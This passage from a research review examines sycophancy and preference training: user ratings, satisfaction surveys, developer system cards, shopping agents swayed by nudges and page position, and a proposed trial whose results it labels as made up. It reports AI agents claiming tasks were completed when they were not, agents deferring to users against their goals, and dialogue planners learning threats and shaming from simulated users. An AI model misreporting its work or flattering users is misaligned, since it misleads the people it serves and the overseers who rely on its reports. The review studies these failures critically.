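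The label "disempowering" can be debatable, as one of Sharma and colleagues' examples shows. A user with a report due hasn't eaten, can't think straight and asks the assistant to decide for her. One reply tells her to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also tells her to eat before returning to the report, but adds that she knows her body and her work better and asks what sounds more doable. Sharma and colleagues count the first reply as disempowering, and the reward model scored it 0.84 against −0.14 for the second. Yet someone in her position might well be glad of the first reply both that evening and the next day, in which case it would be the one that served the user. They accept that deferring isn't harmful in itself and that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer.

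Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took months, and different people may have begun to leave ratings. As models improve, users also have fewer basic failures to report, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. Both trends could be real, because sycophancy tests can give every model the same prompts, while logs also change with the people using the assistant.

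### When satisfaction scores can't separate the platforms

Outside researchers don't have access to developers' logs, but they can survey users of several assistants. Awan and colleagues collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit communities and professional networks. They compared platforms using the 237 responses from the second of two waves. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

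The survey found no reliable difference between these scores, but that doesn't mean the three assistants are equally good. Only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek. With samples this small, Claude's true score could be about a third of a point above or below ChatGPT's. Nearly 80% of those who described their habits used AI chat almost daily, so the survey also missed most casual users and people who had stopped using it.

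Users' histories seem to matter more to ratings than the platform does. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who had tried another one first rated it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the 0.85-point gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the seven platforms. Expectations may explain the difference between the two groups of users, or the groups may differ in other ways. Awan and colleagues point out that dissatisfied users are more likely to have left, which raises the score of a long-established product.

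Only 5 of 170 complaints concerned sycophancy, compared with 38 about made-up facts. Users may not mind being agreed with, or they may not notice it, and satisfaction scores don't show which. Similar scores across the leading assistants also don't show whether preference training helps, because all of them have had some form of it.

### How developers now report sycophancy

Since the GPT-4o episode, developers have reported on sycophancy more often in system cards, the technical reports they publish with their models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Tracking both is sensible because a developer can easily reduce sycophancy by making an assistant disagreeable.

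In one test of user well-being, Anthropic has newer models take over conversations that older models sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. The test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, which is harder than starting well. The percentages are not sycophancy scores.

*R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an outside assessment of developers' claims, reports Anthropic's statement that its 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. The scores come from Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and another grades the conversation. The assessment repeats Anthropic's announcement and isn't an independent test. A relative figure also doesn't show the starting rate, since a fall from 50% to 10% and one from 5% to 1% are both reductions of 80%.

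Later summaries are broader. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, groups user well-being with the company's usage policy, bias and integrity, and describes the results as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that in November Anthropic described the model behind Fable 5.2 as equal to or better than recent versions on most alignment measures. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI likewise described its GPT-6.2 models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Sycophancy could still have become worse in these models, because these last two claims cover most measures rather than all of them.

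OpenAI has published tests for several related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health, and reports that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. But an assistant could pass these tests and still praise a bad business plan. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) include mental health, factual errors, deception of users and cases that users had flagged. Flagged cases are useful, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed, so they miss users who were happy with a false belief.

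On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free version, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. On OpenAI's health questions, answers became about 12% shorter and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On its mental health test, the score fell from 51.7 to 48.7.

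The AI news site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI released no comparative results on flattery. Outsiders can therefore see some of what users lost, but not how much less the model flatters them. They also can't tell whether removing the flattery caused the errors, because the answers became shorter at the same time. In the experiments on training for warmth, the warmer models made more mistakes, so a less flattering assistant need not be less accurate. OpenAI could separate the two changes by testing one version that is only shorter and another that only flatters less.

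## Agents that choose and act for a user

An agent that books, buys or changes an order can spend a user's money on a biased choice before the user notices. Suppose a woman is buying a flight on a website that preselects three extras at $15 each. A chat assistant that tends to favor preselected options might tell her the extras look sensible, but she can still untick them. An agent with the same tendency goes straight on to payment. If it keeps each extra 90% of the time, it adds $40.50 to her fare on average.

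Other biases that seem considerate in conversation can harm the user when an agent acts for them. Models favour even splits in economic games, but this would lose the user money if the agent were haggling over a refund. A cautious agent may keep stopping for permission and never finish. An agreeable agent may tell the user it has changed their order when it has changed only part of it.

Researchers can check the order, the price or the code without asking the user's opinion. But most of these studies compare released models, so they can't show which stage of training produced a bias.

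### Defaults and suggestions

A nudge presents options in a way that steers choices without removing any option or changing its price. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. It extends a workshop paper, *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making*, which covered only default options.

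In the game, each basket holds hidden quantities of several prizes, and each prize is worth a known number of points. The player can spend 2 points to reveal a quantity before picking a basket. In half the rounds, the game first offers a default basket, which the player can accept or decline. The default is the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. If prize A is worth 5 points and prize B 25, a basket with nine As and three Bs is worth 120 points, and one with two As and seven Bs is worth 185. The default would be the first basket because it holds more prizes.

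| Player | Chose the default when offered it | Average points, no offer | Average points, with offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 151.1 | 177.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 90% | 159.6 | 175.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 90% | 163.0 | 178.3 |

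People picked the same basket 51% of the time when the game didn't offer it as the default, so the default swayed them strongly too. It swayed most of the models more, though Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't differ significantly from people.

This didn't lower the models' scores, because the fullest basket was usually a good one. On its own, Claude 3 Haiku scored slightly worse than random choice (150 points), but it scored about as well as people when it accepted every default. An agent that can't judge the options well may serve its user better by accepting a carefully chosen default.

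The result was different when the game suggested a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest quantity. People took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models 62–99% of the time. People averaged 172.1 points in these rounds, while every model did significantly worse, at 136.6 to 158.9. GPT-4o had matched people in rounds without a suggestion (171.4 points against 171.0), so the suggestion lowered its score by at least 12 points. A shop chooses its defaults and suggestions partly for its own profit, so an agent that follows them this readily will choose well for its user only when they suit that user.

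Cherep and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step and showed them examples of people's games. Some models then played more like people, but they remained too easily swayed. They suggest that sycophancy learned from human feedback may be one cause, but they didn't test this. The sycophancy would have to be of a broad kind, since a default comes from the website and contains no information about what the agent's user believes or wants.

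### Agents in online shops

More recent models behave similarly when they operate a real browser. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, for 21,600 choices in total. The shop either showed the two products without a nudge, preselected one, or labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so agents that ignored the nudge would pick the favoured product half the time.

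With reasoning switched off, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time and picked the labelled one 96% of the time. With reasoning set to high, the figures were 86% and 98%. These are averages, and the models differed widely. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of keeping the default from 84% to 48%, the rate expected by chance. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate of following the label from 91% to 99%.

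Halimeh and colleagues conclude that agents responded more to nudges than people did in the experiment the study adapted, and that reasoning changes which nudges work but doesn't protect against them. The second conclusion treats both nudges, the satisfaction label and the default, as influences to resist. But a satisfaction label is information about the product, and the agents' instructions gave no other preference to go on, so a sensible human assistant would probably follow it too. Keeping the default is harder to defend, though with two similar loaves of bread it may not leave the user worse off.

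*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) includes choices that have a right answer. In one test, a simulated shop showed eight products in two rows of four, identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly cheaper item about 9% of the time. These mistakes cost little money. Missing a 1% discount on a $50 purchase 63% of the time costs about 32 cents per purchase on average.

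A product's position on the page could matter more. Allouah and colleagues shuffled real product listings, varied their prices and ratings, and estimated how much each feature changed the agents' choices. In their model, the chance of picking a product is proportional to exp(score). For GPT-4.1, a place in the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score, and a place in the first column rather than the last adds 1.122. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%, compared with 12.5% for an agent that ignored position. The user could easily miss the best buy if it were at the bottom right.

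Instructing the agents to ignore position didn't help much, and the effect remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. The preferred positions also differed between models. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle ones. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top. A model update could therefore change what an agent buys for a user, even if nobody intended it to.

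Sellers can exploit such leanings. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI use sales data to rewrite only a product's description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. The study had no human shoppers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people have similar leanings.

### High ratings for unfinished work

In a customer service test, a simulated customer asked an agent to change every T-shirt in his pending orders to a purple one in size small. The agent checked his identity, listed the options and reported that it had completed both changes. Three people who read the conversation rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average. But the order database showed that the agent had left one of the pending orders unchanged, so it had failed the task.

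*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) uses such cases to test a common way for developers to choose between agents. Language models play the customers, another model grades the conversations, and the developer releases the agent with the higher grade. The three researchers, who work at Amazon, compared grades and ratings with a check of what each agent had done. For airline tasks, a program checked the database and whether the agent had given the customer the required information. For retail tasks, a language model also judged some of the requirements.

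Three people rated 150 of these conversations for satisfaction. The agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations rated at least 5 out of 7 (57.5%) and in 63 of the 110 rated lower (57.3%). A high rating therefore gave no information about whether the agent had done the job.

The raters had little chance of knowing whether the agent had made a mistake, because they saw what the customer would see, without the agent's actions in the database. They were told to rate how it felt to be served. They also weren't the customers. A real customer would find out when the wrong shirt arrived and might then change her rating, as buyers did in the shopping trial by Liang and colleagues. The result therefore applies to ratings that people give before they can see what the agent did.

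Bodhwani and colleagues also ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations, four of which they had deliberately impaired. One of the four stopped every conversation after six steps and completed none of its tasks, yet human raters gave its conversations an average of 4.64 out of 7, the second-highest score of the 12. The other three impaired configurations limited the length of each message and scored only 2.69 to 3.12. Raters apparently didn't notice the unfinished tasks, though they did notice when messages were cut off. The exact ranking is uncertain because each configuration had only about a dozen rated conversations.

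To express the difference between how an agent seems and how it performs, the paper calculates a satisfaction surplus:

surplus = (average rating − 1) / 6 − share of tasks completed

The surplus is an agent's rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, minus the share of tasks it completed. Subtracting 1 from a seven-point rating and dividing by 6 does the rescaling. The configuration that stopped after six steps completed 0% of its tasks, so the human ratings give it a surplus of (4.64 − 1) / 6 − 0 = 0.61. The paper's own surpluses use ratings from a language model playing a shopper. One version of the open model Qwen3-32B had a rating of 5.60 and completed 37% of its tasks, for a surplus of 0.77 − 0.37 = 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6 at one setting had a rating of 5.97 and completed 87%, for a surplus of −0.04. Claude's completion rate was more than twice Qwen's, but its rating was only 0.37 points higher.

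A surplus of zero doesn't mean that ratings are accurate, because equating a rating of 4 with completing half the tasks is arbitrary. The measure is more useful for tracking one agent through changes in training. Suppose a new version raises the average rating from 5.0 to 5.6 while completed tasks fall from 60% to 55%. The surplus rises from 0.07 to 0.22, a sign that the agent has become more pleasing without becoming more useful. Bodhwani and colleagues didn't compare versions with different preference training, so their results don't show whether preference training increases the surplus.

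### What users of a coding agent preferred

Ratings from people with a stake in the work may be more informative. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied about 15,000 people who used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own projects. Whenever the agent finished a stretch of work, the chat window displayed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, with an average of 4.07 stars.

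Only about 5% of sessions had a rating, which raises the same doubts as thumbs data from chat assistants. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent pushed code to the project's shared store. They then combined the predictions with the real ratings:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

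The weight λ is larger when predictions follow the real ratings closely. Suppose the rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts 4.0 for those sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 4.0. Because the same model makes both predictions, a tendency to predict too high or too low cancels out.

The method narrowed the uncertainty by about 40% on average. But it assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, and users who left ratings had sent more messages. If users who left no rating were unhappy in ways the 15 features don't capture, the estimate wouldn't reflect that. The predictions also correlated only weakly with actual ratings (0.29).

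Chen and colleagues randomly assigned new conversations to different versions of the agent. Satisfaction was 5.86% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Showing users the agent's plan raised satisfaction by 3.1%. In a separate test, satisfaction was 7.83% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, and users sent 32% fewer messages. The researchers interpret the drop in messages as a sign that users gave up earlier. It could also mean that the agent needed less help, but there were 16% fewer code pushes too, which supports their interpretation.

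On standard tests of coding ability, GPT-5 usually did better than Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives GPT-5's result minus Claude Sonnet 4's, so a negative number means Claude did better.

| Type of task | Difference in user ratings | Difference on a matching benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing automated build checks | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing known problems in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
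| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

Users and benchmarks favoured different models in three of the seven rows. Some of these comparisons rest on as few as 35 ratings, so a single row could easily be wrong. The disagreement on vaguely described problems and new programs is still plausible, because users have to explain what they want as they go in those tasks, while benchmarks mostly give the agent a complete description and no user to ask.

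We also can't conclude that the users were right, because the study didn't check whether their programs worked. The GAUGE results are a reason to want that check. Users may have preferred Claude Sonnet 4 because it understood them better or because it described its work more pleasantly. Satisfaction was weakly correlated with code pushes (0.12), so the ratings had some connection to the work, but a pleasant manner could still have had a large influence on them.

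### Models in place of users and judges

Developers use simulated users because trials with people are slow and expensive, but an agent may learn what works on the simulator rather than on people. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines four dialogue planners for this problem. A dialogue planner chooses the next move in a conversation, such as making a counter-offer or showing sympathy, and a language model puts the move into words. The tasks were haggling over a price, comforting someone in distress and persuading someone to donate to charity.

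Each conversation involved an agent, a simulated user and a critic that scored the outcome. The researchers tried every combination of three language models in these roles, running 324 experiments across the planners and tasks. They then measured how similar the planner's mix of moves was between combinations, where 1 means identical. In haggling, similarity fell to 0.2–0.4 when they replaced the model that played the user, but stayed at 0.6–0.8 when they replaced only the agent's model or the critic's. In emotional support, replacing the model that played the user lowered similarity to 0.1–0.3.

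The planners had therefore adapted mainly to the simulated user. If one simulated user responds warmly to reassurance and another to advice, planners developed against each will treat the same distressed person differently. Giving the simulated users varied personalities didn't solve the problem. If anything, the planners favored a few moves more strongly, though the change wasn't statistically significant.

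The simulator's weaknesses can also teach an agent to behave badly. Huang and colleagues added unacceptable moves, such as threats in haggling and shaming in requests for donations. Over ten rounds of training, planners used these moves increasingly often, and their measured success generally rose. In one conversation, a simulated seller cut the price of a sofa set from $550 to $420 as the buyer criticised it and threatened to walk away. Huang and colleagues attribute the seller's compliance to how its underlying model was trained. If that is right, training with an agreeable simulated user can make an agent pushy. Nobody tested this with a firmer seller or a real one, and the researchers used special prompts to get the models to carry out the bad moves at all.

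These planners learned from simulated outcomes rather than human preferences, so the study provides little evidence about RLHF. Both this study and Sun and colleagues' trial with real people are reasons to be wary of agents that look better in simulation.

A simulator may still be good enough to rank agents roughly. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the Claude model that played their customers with GPT-5.4, the share of tasks completed by the same set of Claude configurations fell from 32% to 21%. But in a larger test of 25 agents from six providers, the judge's ranking correlated with the ranking by completed tasks almost equally well with either simulator (0.94 and 0.93).

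Model judges are similarly limited by what they can see. A judge that read only the visible conversation approved agents that had failed 32.7% of the time, when 40.2% of all the conversations were failures. The figure was 20.0% for a judge that also saw the task and the agent's actions. Judges also tend to agree with people who have the same information. Two judges' scores had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with the three raters' satisfaction scores. But when Chen and colleagues gave three models complete records of coding sessions, the models' predictions had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.23 with the users' ratings. A user knows what she wanted and may have run the code, while a judge has to guess her intent and the code's results from the record.

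The choice of judge can also favour one company's agents. On a seven-point scale, switching the judge from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised Claude agents' scores by 0.75 points more than other agents' scores. Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference, but the result would be the same if GPT-5.5 had scored Claude agents too low.

Even the better-informed judge ranked the worse of two agents higher 31% of the time when their success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, compared with less than 1% of the time when the gap was larger. Averaging four judges left the 31% error rate unchanged because they tended to make the same mistakes. Versions of an agent from before and after a round of preference training will often be about this close.

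## A study that would answer the question

None of the studies so far follows one bias from the training data to what users think of their decisions weeks later. The design proposed here would do that for an agent with tools. Nobody has run it, and its results below are made up. Researchers would train four versions of one agent and randomly assign each participant to use one for the insurance choice. The bias under study is deference, which here means recommending the plan a user first leaned towards even when it doesn't fit her stated goal.

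### Four versions of one agent

All four versions start from the same base model and go through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Version | Training after SFT |
|---|---|
| SFT-only | None |
| Immediate | Preference training on choices that raters make as soon as they have read two answers |
| Debiased | The same comparisons, altered so that agreeing with the user no longer makes an answer more likely to win |
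| Hindsight | The same pairs of answers, with choices that raters make after seeing how each plan turns out |

Comparing the immediate version with the SFT-only one shows whether preference training adds deference. Comparing the immediate version with the debiased one shows how deference affects users, because the rest of the training is the same. Comparing the hindsight version with the debiased one shows whether better-informed judgements help more than removing one known bias.

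People have to make these judgements, because a bias that an agent picks up from another model's answers is weak evidence about human feedback. Each rater reads a user's goal, her initial preference and two recommendations, one for each plan, and picks the better recommendation. The rater then sees what both plans would cost over ten typical years and picks again. The first picks train the immediate version and the second picks train the hindsight version, so the two versions differ only in what the raters knew. As a rough guide to scale, Liang and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons for each of their tasks. They simulated their raters, partly because exposing real people to real consequences is difficult and raises ethical problems.

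Raters are shown ten years so that each rater sees the $5,000 bill once. If they saw a single year, nine out of ten would see no bill, and the basic plan would look right to them. An agent trained on those judgements would recommend the basic plan to almost everyone, including people who couldn't pay the bill.

For the debiased version, researchers reverse the user's stated leaning in a random half of the comparisons. They leave her goal and the rater's pick unchanged, and edit any sentence in the answers that mentions the leaning. If the agreeing answer won 60% of the original comparisons, it now wins 60% of the unchanged half and 40% of the reversed half, or 50% overall.

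Earlier attempts to remove a bias from preference data show why the result needs checking. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models relied less on five known biases after further training on examples that count against them. But for sycophancy, the models' mismatch with human preferences rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because they already favoured it less than people did and the training widened the gap. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a corrected reward model to train a chat model. It tests for sycophancy by checking whether a reply contains the phrase "Yes, you are right." That test would miss an agent that avoids the phrase but still signs the user up for the wrong plan.

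Both answers in a pair should follow the same instructions on tone and stay under the same word limit, so that warmth and length don't decide the comparisons. Researchers should then check that the four finished versions still sound alike. Because ordinary RLHF normally changes an agent's tone as well, the trial would not measure its full effect, only the effect of deference and whatever else the agent learns from the comparisons.

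Two runs of the same training can produce slightly different models. Researchers should train each version three times and divide its users among the three resulting models. Otherwise they could mistake a chance difference between runs for an effect of the training data.

### Testing the bias before anyone uses the agent

Before recruiting users, researchers give each version 500 insurance decisions that weren't in its training data. Each decision appears twice with the same goal, once with a user who leans towards the full plan and once with a user who leans towards the basic one. The deference score is the share of full-plan choices in the first case minus the share in the second. It is 0 for an agent that ignores the user's leaning and 1 for an agent that always follows it. Researchers should switch on the agent's tools and score the plan it enters on the form, whatever it tells the user.

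The trial goes ahead only if the immediate version is clearly more deferential than both the SFT-only and the debiased versions. If it is no more deferential than the SFT-only version, preference training didn't produce the bias in this agent, so the first link doesn't hold. If the debiased version is still deferential, the correction didn't work. That could easily happen, because Blank and colleagues found that a model can become deferential when trained on answers that aren't.

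A small test with people is also worthwhile. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran one with 297 participants before the existing trial closest to this one. They used a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a chat model's internal activity at different strengths, to make the model colder or more friendly and relationship-seeking. Participants rated the model as more relationship-seeking with each increase in strength, with little loss of coherence.

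But the vector also raised the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark, from 36.9% at the coldest setting tested to 88.6% at the warmest. The main trial used a narrower range, but its results could still reflect the model's agreement with users as well as its warmth. The insurance study needs a similar check for changes in traits it isn't meant to vary.

### The choice and three measurements

Each participant receives $60 to spend on a scaled-down version of the insurance choice, so she can't lose her own money. The full plan costs $9, and the basic plan is free but carries a one-in-ten chance of a $50 bill. She keeps $51 with the full plan and $55 on average with the basic one, a difference of $4 instead of the original $400.

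Before using the agent, she writes down her goal and says which plan she leans towards. She might want the highest average payment, or to be certain of keeping at least $40. The agent can look up the terms, work out the costs and enrol her. She can open the same terms herself, unlike the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' trial.

She makes ten such choices over two weeks, with different premiums, bills and odds each time. The computer then draws one of them to count for money. Researchers take three measurements:

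- The rating comes after each session. It should ask how useful the agent was separately from how pleasant it was, because Kirk and colleagues' participants found the relationship-seeking models more engaging and likeable but no more helpful.
- The result is the share of her ten choices that fit the goal she wrote down.
- The later judgement comes four weeks after the last session. She sees the ten-year costs of both plans for the choice that counts, says whether she would choose the same way again and answers the Decision Regret Scale.

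Only then does she learn whether she got the bill. She receives the money whether or not she answers the follow-up.

Each participant uses the same version of the agent throughout the study. Chen and colleagues assigned versions of their coding agent by conversation, so one person could use several. That works for ratings given immediately, but no one could trace a judgement made weeks later to one version.

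### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed per version depends on d, the size of the effect in standard deviations:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.5, the formula gives 63 people. An exact calculation in *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*, the plan for a trial in Vietnam, gives 64.

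Ibrahim and colleagues found a rise of 0.54 in ratings of emotional support, which takes about 54 people per group to detect, and a drop of 0.20 in social satisfaction, which takes about 392. A trial with 54 people per group would detect an effect of 0.20 only about 18% of the time. Researchers would probably conclude from such a trial that users liked the agent and came to no harm, even if the harm was real.

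Testing several differences raises the required sample size further. The trial compares the immediate version with three others on three outcomes, which makes nine tests. If the versions were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one test would show a false difference 37% of the time. Researchers should therefore name the later judgement as the main outcome and correct for its three comparisons. Under the Holm correction, which Ibrahim and colleagues also used, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. An 80% chance of meeting the strictest threshold requires 20.9/d² people per version, or about 523 for an effect of 0.20.

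Ten ratings from one person are worth less than ten ratings from ten people, because someone who likes the agent on Monday will probably like it on Tuesday. Medical and educational researchers face the same problem with patients of one doctor or students in one class. They measure it with the intracluster correlation, ρ. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* defines this as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. Here each user is a cluster of conversations. With m conversations per user, the number of conversations needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

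design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten conversations per person and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Detecting a difference of 0.20 in ratings therefore takes 392 × 3.7, or about 1,450, conversations per version, from 145 people. A team that stopped at 392 conversations from 40 people would be far too confident in its result.

More conversations per person soon stop helping, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* warns about larger clusters in general. Even with 100 conversations each, the trial would need about 120 people per version. The later judgement still needs 523 people per version, because each participant gives only one, so it determines the size of the trial.

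The ρ of 0.3 is an assumption that researchers should replace with an estimate from a pilot. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.2, but conversations with one person may be more alike than students in one class. The regret ratings in the study of social media use imply a ρ of about 0.2 and a design effect of 2.8. If some people have more conversations than others, researchers can use the average for m, or the maximum to be cautious.

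### People who leave and effects that fade

Some participants won't return after four weeks. In one of Kirk and colleagues' studies, 86.5% of people returned for a survey about a month after a single session. At that rate, the insurance trial has to start with 605 people per version, or 2,420 in all, to finish with 523 per version. A longer gap would require many more people. *Living with AI Companions* reports that only 37.1% of participants returned after about a year, which would mean starting with about 1,410 people per version.

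The people who leave may differ from those who stay. Researchers should compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who stopped using the agent. They can also adjust the later judgements statistically for dropout. *Living with AI Companions* does this with a Heckman correction, which models who comes back and accounts for it in the main analysis. Any such adjustment relies on assumptions that data from the missing people might have shown to be wrong.

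In the worst case, participants who don't return could reverse the debiased group's 10-point lead. Suppose that, of those who return, 70% of the debiased group and 60% of the immediate group would make the same choice again. If every missing person in the debiased group would have said no, and every missing person in the immediate group yes, the true shares would be 60.6% and 65.4%. That is very unlikely, but the lead isn't safe from dropout. Reminders and a short follow-up survey will help more than a better statistical adjustment. Dropout is less of a problem for the result, because the enrolment records show which plan each participant took in every session she attended.

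The insurance trial uses ten sessions rather than one because ratings can change as the novelty wears off. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chat model every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking models less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. A developer who collected only first-session ratings would have overestimated the appeal of relationship-seeking models almost threefold. In the insurance trial, researchers can compare the ratings gap at the first and tenth sessions.

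Their trial also gives a reason to test more than two levels of a trait, since engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate setting and fell at the strongest. If a little deference is good for users and a lot is bad, comparing the immediate version with the debiased one would show only which of those two amounts is better. A follow-up trial could produce an agent with an intermediate amount of deference by reversing the leaning in a smaller share of the comparisons.

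### What each pattern of results would mean

The table compares the immediate version with the debiased one. "Better" means that the deferential agent did better on that measure.

| Rating | Result | Later judgement | Likely meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | Deference serves users | Keep it |
| Better | Better | Worse | Users reached their stated goal but no longer want it, or dislike how they reached it | Interview users before changing anything |
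| Better | Worse | Better | Users are content with choices that miss their goal | Ask whether the goal changed or they misread the costs |
| Better | Worse | Worse | Deference pleases users at first and then costs them | Remove it |
| Worse | Better | Better | Users value deference only later | Keep it, and stop selecting agents by immediate ratings |
| Worse | Better | Worse | The choices fit, but users resent the agent or the choice | Keep the advice and change how the agent gives it |
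| Worse | Worse | Better | Probably chance or a faulty measure | Repeat the trial |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Deference harms users and they notice | Remove it |

If the plausible range for a difference between two versions lies entirely within 0.2 standard deviations of zero, researchers can treat the versions as equal on that measure and choose between them using the other measures. If the range includes zero but extends beyond 0.2 standard deviations, the trial is inconclusive on that measure.

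Suppose the results are as follows.

| Version | Deference score | Rating (1–7) | Choices that fit the goal | Regret after four weeks (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT-only | 0.10 | 5.0 | 59% | 30 |
| Immediate | 0.35 | 5.8 | 58% | 31 |
| Debiased | 0.12 | 5.4 | 68% | 26 |
| Hindsight | 0.15 | 5.5 | 70% | 25 |

The immediate version is more deferential than the SFT-only one, so the first link holds. Its users rate it 0.4 points higher than the debiased version, but the share of their choices that fit their goals is 10 percentage points lower. With 605 people making ten choices each and a design effect of 3.7, the margin of error on that gap is about 3 points. Regret is 5 points higher, with a margin of about 2.4 if the scores have a standard deviation of 20. These results match the fourth row of the decision table (better, worse, worse), so the developer should remove the deference.

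A trial with only the first two versions would have missed this. Their choices fit users' goals almost equally often, so preference training would seem only to raise ratings. The debiased version shows that the comparisons also improved the agent's choices by 9 points, but deference cancelled the gain. The hindsight version does slightly better, but the difference is within the margin of error, so these results wouldn't justify paying for hindsight judgements.

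Researchers should preregister the decision table, outcomes and analyses. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials, includes an item on where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says readers shouldn't have to infer what researchers probably did. For this trial, that would also mean releasing the comparisons and trained models, because others would need them to check that only deference was removed.

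### Consent and harm

The trial deliberately gives some people an agent that may advise them badly. One defence is that nobody yet knows which version is worst, and that the immediate version resembles what many people already use. That defence weakens as evidence accumulates, so an independent monitor should check the results partway through and stop the trial if one group is doing much worse, using a rule the researchers set in advance.

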